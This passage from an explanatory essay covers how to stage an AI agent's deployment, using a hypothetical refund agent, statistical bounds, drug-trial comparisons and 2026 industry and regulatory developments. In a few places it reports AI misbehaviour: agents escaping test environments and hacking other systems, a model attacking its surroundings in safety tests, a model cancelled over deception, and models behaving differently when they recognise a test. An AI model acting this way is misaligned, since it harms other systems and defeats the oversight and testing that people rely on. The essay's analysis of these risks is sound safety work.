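Companies also have legal reasons to say little. Customers or regulators may use a detailed log as evidence that a developer knew about a failure. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Reuters reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, after the companies disclosed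 that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

The European Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. But the facts in the report could still help somebody who sues. Drug companies face the same risk and have to report anyway, and some hid serious harms until prosecutors fined them. For AI, a legal duty to report would be easier to enforce if regulators could check the reports against the agents' logs, because they could then find incidents that companies hadn't reported.

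## How can an agent's deployment be staged so that each stage justifies the next?

A deployment stage justifies the next one if it has tested the conditions the next one will bring and the company can bear the failures that the evidence hasn't ruled out. A count of trouble-free runs can't establish either condition by itself. After 500 clean runs, the refund shop could still see about 30 failures in the next 5,000. The shop may accept that risk if each failure is a wrong payment of $50, but no count of clean runs can justify the step if a single failure would ruin the shop.

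### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Drug trials are a good model for staging an agent's deployment. Phase I has to provide enough information to design phase II, and a committee reviews the results from patients on one dose before anyone receives a higher one. For an agent, the equivalent of the dose is how much it may do without a person's approval. A shop can raise that amount in steps and wait at each step for slow harms to appear, since a customer may take three weeks to notice a missing refund.

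The comparison with drugs is weaker on how long evidence lasts. A drug stays the same, but an agent changes whenever the company replaces the model, rewords the instructions or adds a tool. The model supplier can also change the servers behind the agent without telling anyone. Part of the shop's record may therefore be out of date before the next stage begins.

Copies of an agent can also all fail at once, whereas patients in a drug trial mostly come to harm independently of one another. A safety board that waits for a sixth case may therefore find that there are already 600. To limit the damage, the shop needs an hourly cap on the total money its copies can pay out, which has no equivalent in a drug trial.

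In other respects, agents are easier to test than drugs. Merck's staff had to phone or visit each family three times after every dose, whereas the shop's software can record every action the agent takes. The shop can also test the agent on simulated customers without harming anyone. It can withdraw the agent in minutes, although this doesn't recover money that has already left its account.

But a model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas an infant's body reacts to a vaccine the same way inside and outside a trial. Fraudsters will also search for requests that fool the agent, so its failure rate can rise after release even if the agent hasn't changed. Drugs don't have this problem, because nobody searches for the patient in whom a drug will fail.

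### How fast to grow

After n clean runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If the next stage is g times as large, it has g × n runs, and the number of failures it could contain at that rate is:

g × n × 3/n = 3g

Tenfold growth could bring up to about 30 failures regardless of the size of the record, whether the shop goes from 500 runs to 5,000 or from 50,000 to 500,000.

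| Size of the next stage, compared with the clean record | Failures not ruled out | Chance of no failure at all |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 3 | 50% |
| twice as large | 6 | 33% |
| 10 times as large | 30 | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 300 | 1% |

The middle column is a cautious upper limit, and the true number will usually be much lower. The last column gives the chance as 1/(1 + g), using Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a tester with no prior knowledge.

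A company that can bear F failures of a certain severity can therefore make the next stage F/3 times as large as its clean record. With a budget of $1,500 for wrong payments of $50, the shop can bear 30 failures, so the next stage can be ten times as large as the record. If it can bear only three, the next stage can't be larger than the record on this evidence. If it can't bear even one, the next stage would have to be less than a third the size of the record. For failures that severe, the shop needs different evidence or a different safeguard, such as a payment limit in ordinary software.

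The shop can also change F by making failures easier to undo. If it holds each refund for a day and checks it before releasing the money, a wrong refund it catches costs almost nothing, so the shop can afford far more of them. This is often cheaper than collecting more runs.

Slower growth takes more stages. To get from 500 runs to a million, the shop needs 11 stages if it doubles the number of runs each time and four if it increases them tenfold. Different failures can also require different growth rates. At each stage, the shop might increase the number of cases the agent reads tenfold but only double the number of payments the agent makes alone.

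### Counting on confidence from before the first run

These limits leave out everything the shop knew before it began. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much confidence in future safety a clean record can support when a company already has some confidence at the start, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They wrote mainly about driverless vehicles, but the calculation applies to any system whose owner has reason to think it may be free of a certain fault.

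Suppose the shop is 92% sure that its payment limit contains no fault, and then sees 10,000 clean runs. By their method, it can be at least 95% confident that no fault will appear in the next 50,000 runs, five times as many as it has seen. The method assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have been missed so far but common enough to appear soon. Here that is a fault that appears about once in 28,000 runs. It would have a 70% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000 runs and an 83% chance of appearing in the next 50,000. Multiplying these two figures by the 8% chance that a fault exists gives a risk of a little under 5%.

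Longer forecasts depend almost entirely on the company's starting confidence that there is no fault. To be 95% confident of a future without failures that is as long as the clean record, a company needs to start 82% sure that there is no fault. For a future ten times as long, it needs to start 93% sure, and for one 100 times as long, about 95% sure, so the clean record has added almost nothing.

Growth also shortens the time this confidence lasts. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record would cover the next ten years if the company kept the same five vehicles, but only the next ten months if it began adding ten a month. If it started by adding three a month for the first year, the time covered would never fall below about 15 months. If the shop doubled its total number of runs every month, a record that covers five times as many future runs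 would always last only about two and a half months.

The method suits the payment limit much better than the agent. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible that very simple systems have a real chance of zero faults, but not generally complex ones that depend on machine learning. They also outline a version for systems that are very unlikely to fail, which needs a steady supply of other evidence as the record grows. In either version, a single failure destroys the confidence built up so far, and future conditions have to resemble past ones. They warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter driving, and the shop has the same problem with returns after Christmas.

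### A plan for the refund agent

A stage can reach its total number of runs without testing the conditions that cause trouble. The hypothetical plan below therefore sets a minimum number of runs for every condition at each stage. It assumes that half of all runs end in a refund of $50 or less.

| Stage | Runs | Runs over 500 steps | Runs with compaction | Unusual requests | Real payments nobody approved first | What is new |
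|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 | old cases and simulated payments |
| 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 0 | real customers, with an employee approving every payment |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 500 | the agent alone approves refunds up to $50, which the shop holds for a day |
| 4 | 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 | ten times the volume |
| 5 | 100,000 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 50,000 | ten times the volume again |
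| 6 | 100,000 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 | 50,000 | the same small refunds leave at once |

Each stage changes either the volume or the agent's permissions, never both, so if wrong payments rise in stage 3, the missing approval is the likely cause. Immediate payment comes last because it removes the chance to undo a mistake. Refunds above $50 and payments to a new bank account still need an employee's approval after stage 6. The shop could extend the agent's permissions to cover these through a separate series of stages.

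The minimum of 300 comes from the rule of three, by which 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1% for that kind of run. The 30 long runs in stages 2 and 3 can rule out only rates above about 10%, but they are meant to show whether real long cases resemble the simulated ones. If one run in 1,000 grows past 500 steps, stage 4 would contain only about ten such runs by chance, so the shop has to send the agent its longest disputes deliberately. It must then report their failure rate separately, because including them would distort the average.

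Stages also need a minimum length. At the full rate of a million runs a month, the 10,000 runs of stage 4 would take less than eight hours, which is too short for customers to complain or reviewers to grow careless. If the shop sends the agent about 1% of its customers, the stage lasts about four weeks.

Stage 2 provides the forecast for stage 3. Suppose employees reject five of the 500 payments the agent proposes. Employees also caught half of the wrong payments the shop planted, so the agent probably proposed about ten wrong payments, or 2%. At that rate, the 5,000 payments made without approval in stage 4 would include 100 wrong ones, more than three times the number the shop can tolerate. The shop should fix the agent and repeat the earlier stages with the new version before going on.

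Only runs that someone has checked count towards a clean record, so processing more payments without checking more adds no evidence. Checking all 50,000 payments in stage 5 takes about 139 hours at ten seconds each. If the shop instead checks a random 3,000, which takes about eight hours, and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A full month of 500,000 payments could then include 500 wrong ones, compared with 30 if the shop had checked all 50,000 and found no errors.

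### When to stop

Before each stage, the shop should decide what would end it, because the people running a rollout will find reasons to continue. For a new version of the agent, the shop can copy the main stopping boundary from REST, Merck's rotavirus vaccine trial. It randomly assigns equal numbers of customers to the old and new versions. Reviewers who don't know which version handled a case decide whether a suspected wrong payment counts.

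With REST's one-sided limit of 2.5%, the earliest possible stop is again at six failures to none, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the two versions were equally reliable. Continuing the calculation that Heyse and colleagues used gives the full boundary:

| Failures of the old version | Failures of the new version at which the rollout stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
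| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 |

Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. If the shop checked only once, after 20 failures, it would stop a harmless new version about 2% of the time. Checking after every failure up to the twentieth raises that to about 5%, and continuing indefinitely would eventually stop every harmless version. The shop can probably accept the extra alarms, as Merck did, since a false alarm only means keeping the old version for another week.

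A company that releases changes every day has to be more careful about false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix repeatedly applied tests that were valid for only one use. This "peeking" produces false alerts, which waste staff time and slow down releases. The paper replaces these tests with sequential ones, whose false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit however often developers check the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests of this kind for counts of events such as errors. One simple sequential test, with the same 2.5% limit, would stop the refund agent at eight failures to none instead of six, so reducing false alarms would mean at least two more wrong payments.

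Neither boundary is very sensitive. If the new version fails three times as often as the old one, the six-to-none boundary stops it within the first 20 failures about 69% of the time. If it fails twice as often, the figure is 39%. The boundary also doesn't detect faults that both versions share.

The shop also needs limits that don't depend on a comparison with the old version. It chose tenfold growth because it could bear 30 wrong payments, so it should stop the rollout at the thirtieth. It should also stop after a single payment to a stranger's bank account, because the agent was never supposed to be able to make one. Software can apply both limits by sending new cases back to employees, without waiting for a meeting.

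### What carries over to a new version

Makers of biological drugs face a milder form of this problem when they change how they produce a drug. Under a 2004 ICH guideline, they compare the product made before the change with the product made after it, mainly in the laboratory. If the two versions are highly similar, and the company knows enough to conclude that the remaining differences won't harm patients, it doesn't have to repeat its clinical trials. Otherwise it may need new studies in animals or people.

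This works because researchers know a good deal about which measurable features of a protein affect patients. Nobody has a comparable list of features for AI models, and two versions that agree on 10,000 requests can still differ on the next one.

The closest equivalent is to replay past cases. Suppose the shop runs its new version on 30,000 old requests with known outcomes, using simulated payments, and the new version decides 300 of them differently. Reviewers can check those 300 in 50 minutes. If they find no new mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the share of such requests that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right. The shop should also replay the old version, because an agent doesn't always decide the same case the same way. If the old version's replayed decisions differ from its original ones in 280 cases, most of the 300 differences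 may be ordinary variation.

Replay has the same limits as deployment simulation. It gives weaker evidence about late decisions than about early ones, and old requests can't include a kind of fraud that began last week.

According to Bishop and colleagues, a company that can convincingly demonstrate that a change doesn't reduce safety can count all of the old version's safe operation as if it belonged to the new version, and any error will be on the side of caution. This is hard to demonstrate for a machine-learning system because, as they point out, repairs may make its failure rate go up and down without any clear improvement. Later research has tried to allow for doubt about whether a change is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work showing that operation before a change can strengthen claims about safety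 when data from after it are scarce.

Evidence about the agent's surroundings stays valid longer than evidence about the agent itself. When the shop replaces the model, it still knows what customers ask for, how often its own employees make mistakes, how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and that its payment limit works. It has to measure again how often the agent errs, forgets a rule after compaction, or accepts a forgery. A reasonable compromise is to repeat stage 1 in full, since simulated runs are cheap. The new version could then go straight to a small group of customers with the delay on payments restored, while the old version serves as the comparison.

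### How companies stage releases now

Software companies already do much of this through canary releases. They send a new version to a small share of users and compares it with a copy of the old version that serves a similar group. If nothing looks wrong, everyone gets the new version. Lindon and colleagues explain that some faults appear only in live use, because no test environment fully matches it.

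Netflix found that comparing averages isn't enough when testing a new version of its software. It measures how long a film takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version can have the same average delay as the old one and still make a few viewers wait far longer, so Netflix compares the whole range of delays. Similarly, a new version of a refund agent could do as well as the old one on average while making a few enormous payments. A canary release that lasts a few hours will also contain few long runs, however many users it has.

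Developers of the most capable models stage access by user and by ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra after concluding that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step help. OpenAI planned to give access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, then to a wider group of defenders. For everyone else, software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks.

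Checks now begin before release. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that an alignment evaluation can block a model even from internal use. Before release, it also tested whether models would attack the systems around them when given a cybersecurity task that was too hard. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could be.

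Early access to most of GPT-6 Astra's abilities ended quickly. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. A few days of use by selected organisations can reveal common faults, but it provides little evidence about failures that develop slowly or about hostile users, whom the selection was meant to keep out. *Path to Astra* doesn't give a number of runs or a failure rate that the early stage had to reach before the next one began, so the early stage was closer to priority access than to a trial.

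OpenAI has also stopped a release before any customer had used the model, when stopping is least disruptive. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, and that the model could do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) links the decision to deception.

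Each developer sets its own safety standard, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no common standard for judging this.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, may produce some outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. President Trump called the accord "morally binding",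 and several academics objected to relying on companies to police themselves.

The companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date. The controls are meant in part to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

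None of these commitments makes a release depend on what an auditor finds. An auditor could still help with staging by checking how many runs a company examined and how many of them failed, since outsiders can't see either number.

### Should a regulator approve each stage?

Some writers want the government to decide when a system may go on sale, as it does with drugs. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The strongest reason for this is that developers gain from an early release while other people bear much of the harm. A required trial would also produce evidence that no company has a reason to pay for alone. Regulators' concern about intussusception led to such evidence in the case of REST.

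In "An FDA for AI?" (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI poorly. A regulator would have trouble defining the product, since many companies adapt the same model. It would also have to test for harms that nobody can yet describe, whereas REST tested for one known illness.

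Of the objections to staged deployment, delay has had the most effect in practice. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026, lets the US government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land (2026), the president put off signing that version after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. CGTN (2026) quotes Sacks calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

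The shorter period limits what reviewers can learn. At the same rate of testing, 30 days yields a third as many runs as 90, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record is three times as high. Reviewers can make up for this by running more copies, but that won't reveal a failure that first appears in an agent's sixth week, because the trial ends before then. But a trial as long as REST, which took four years, would assess a model that its developer had replaced several times. Delay also harms people, as it did when poor countries waited for a rotavirus vaccine.

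The cost of approval would fall hardest on small companies. The shop can afford 300 long simulated runs, but an approval process designed for a frontier developer could cost more than the agent saves. Requiring that process for refunds would make little sense, since the shop bears most of the losses itself and can reverse many of them.

The third worry is that approval would reassure people more than it should. About a third of new drugs have an important safety problem after the FDA approves them, even though the drugs themselves stay the same, whereas an approved agent could have a new model by the following month. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't tell what a reviewer tested. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates objected that the framework behind the June order was confidential and asked the president to publish it.

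These objections are much stronger against approving every agent than against approving a few permissions. If a failure would be intolerable and irreversible, as with an agent that controls a power grid, clean runs alone can never justify expanding the deployment. The decision then depends on arguments about safeguards and prior confidence, and the developer is badly placed to judge its own arguments. A regulator could approve that permission for a fixed number of runs instead of approving the model permanently. Drug companies often finish their promised follow-up studies late and keep selling the drug in the meantime. To avoid this, an agent's permission could expire unless the company had delivered the evidence from the previous stage.
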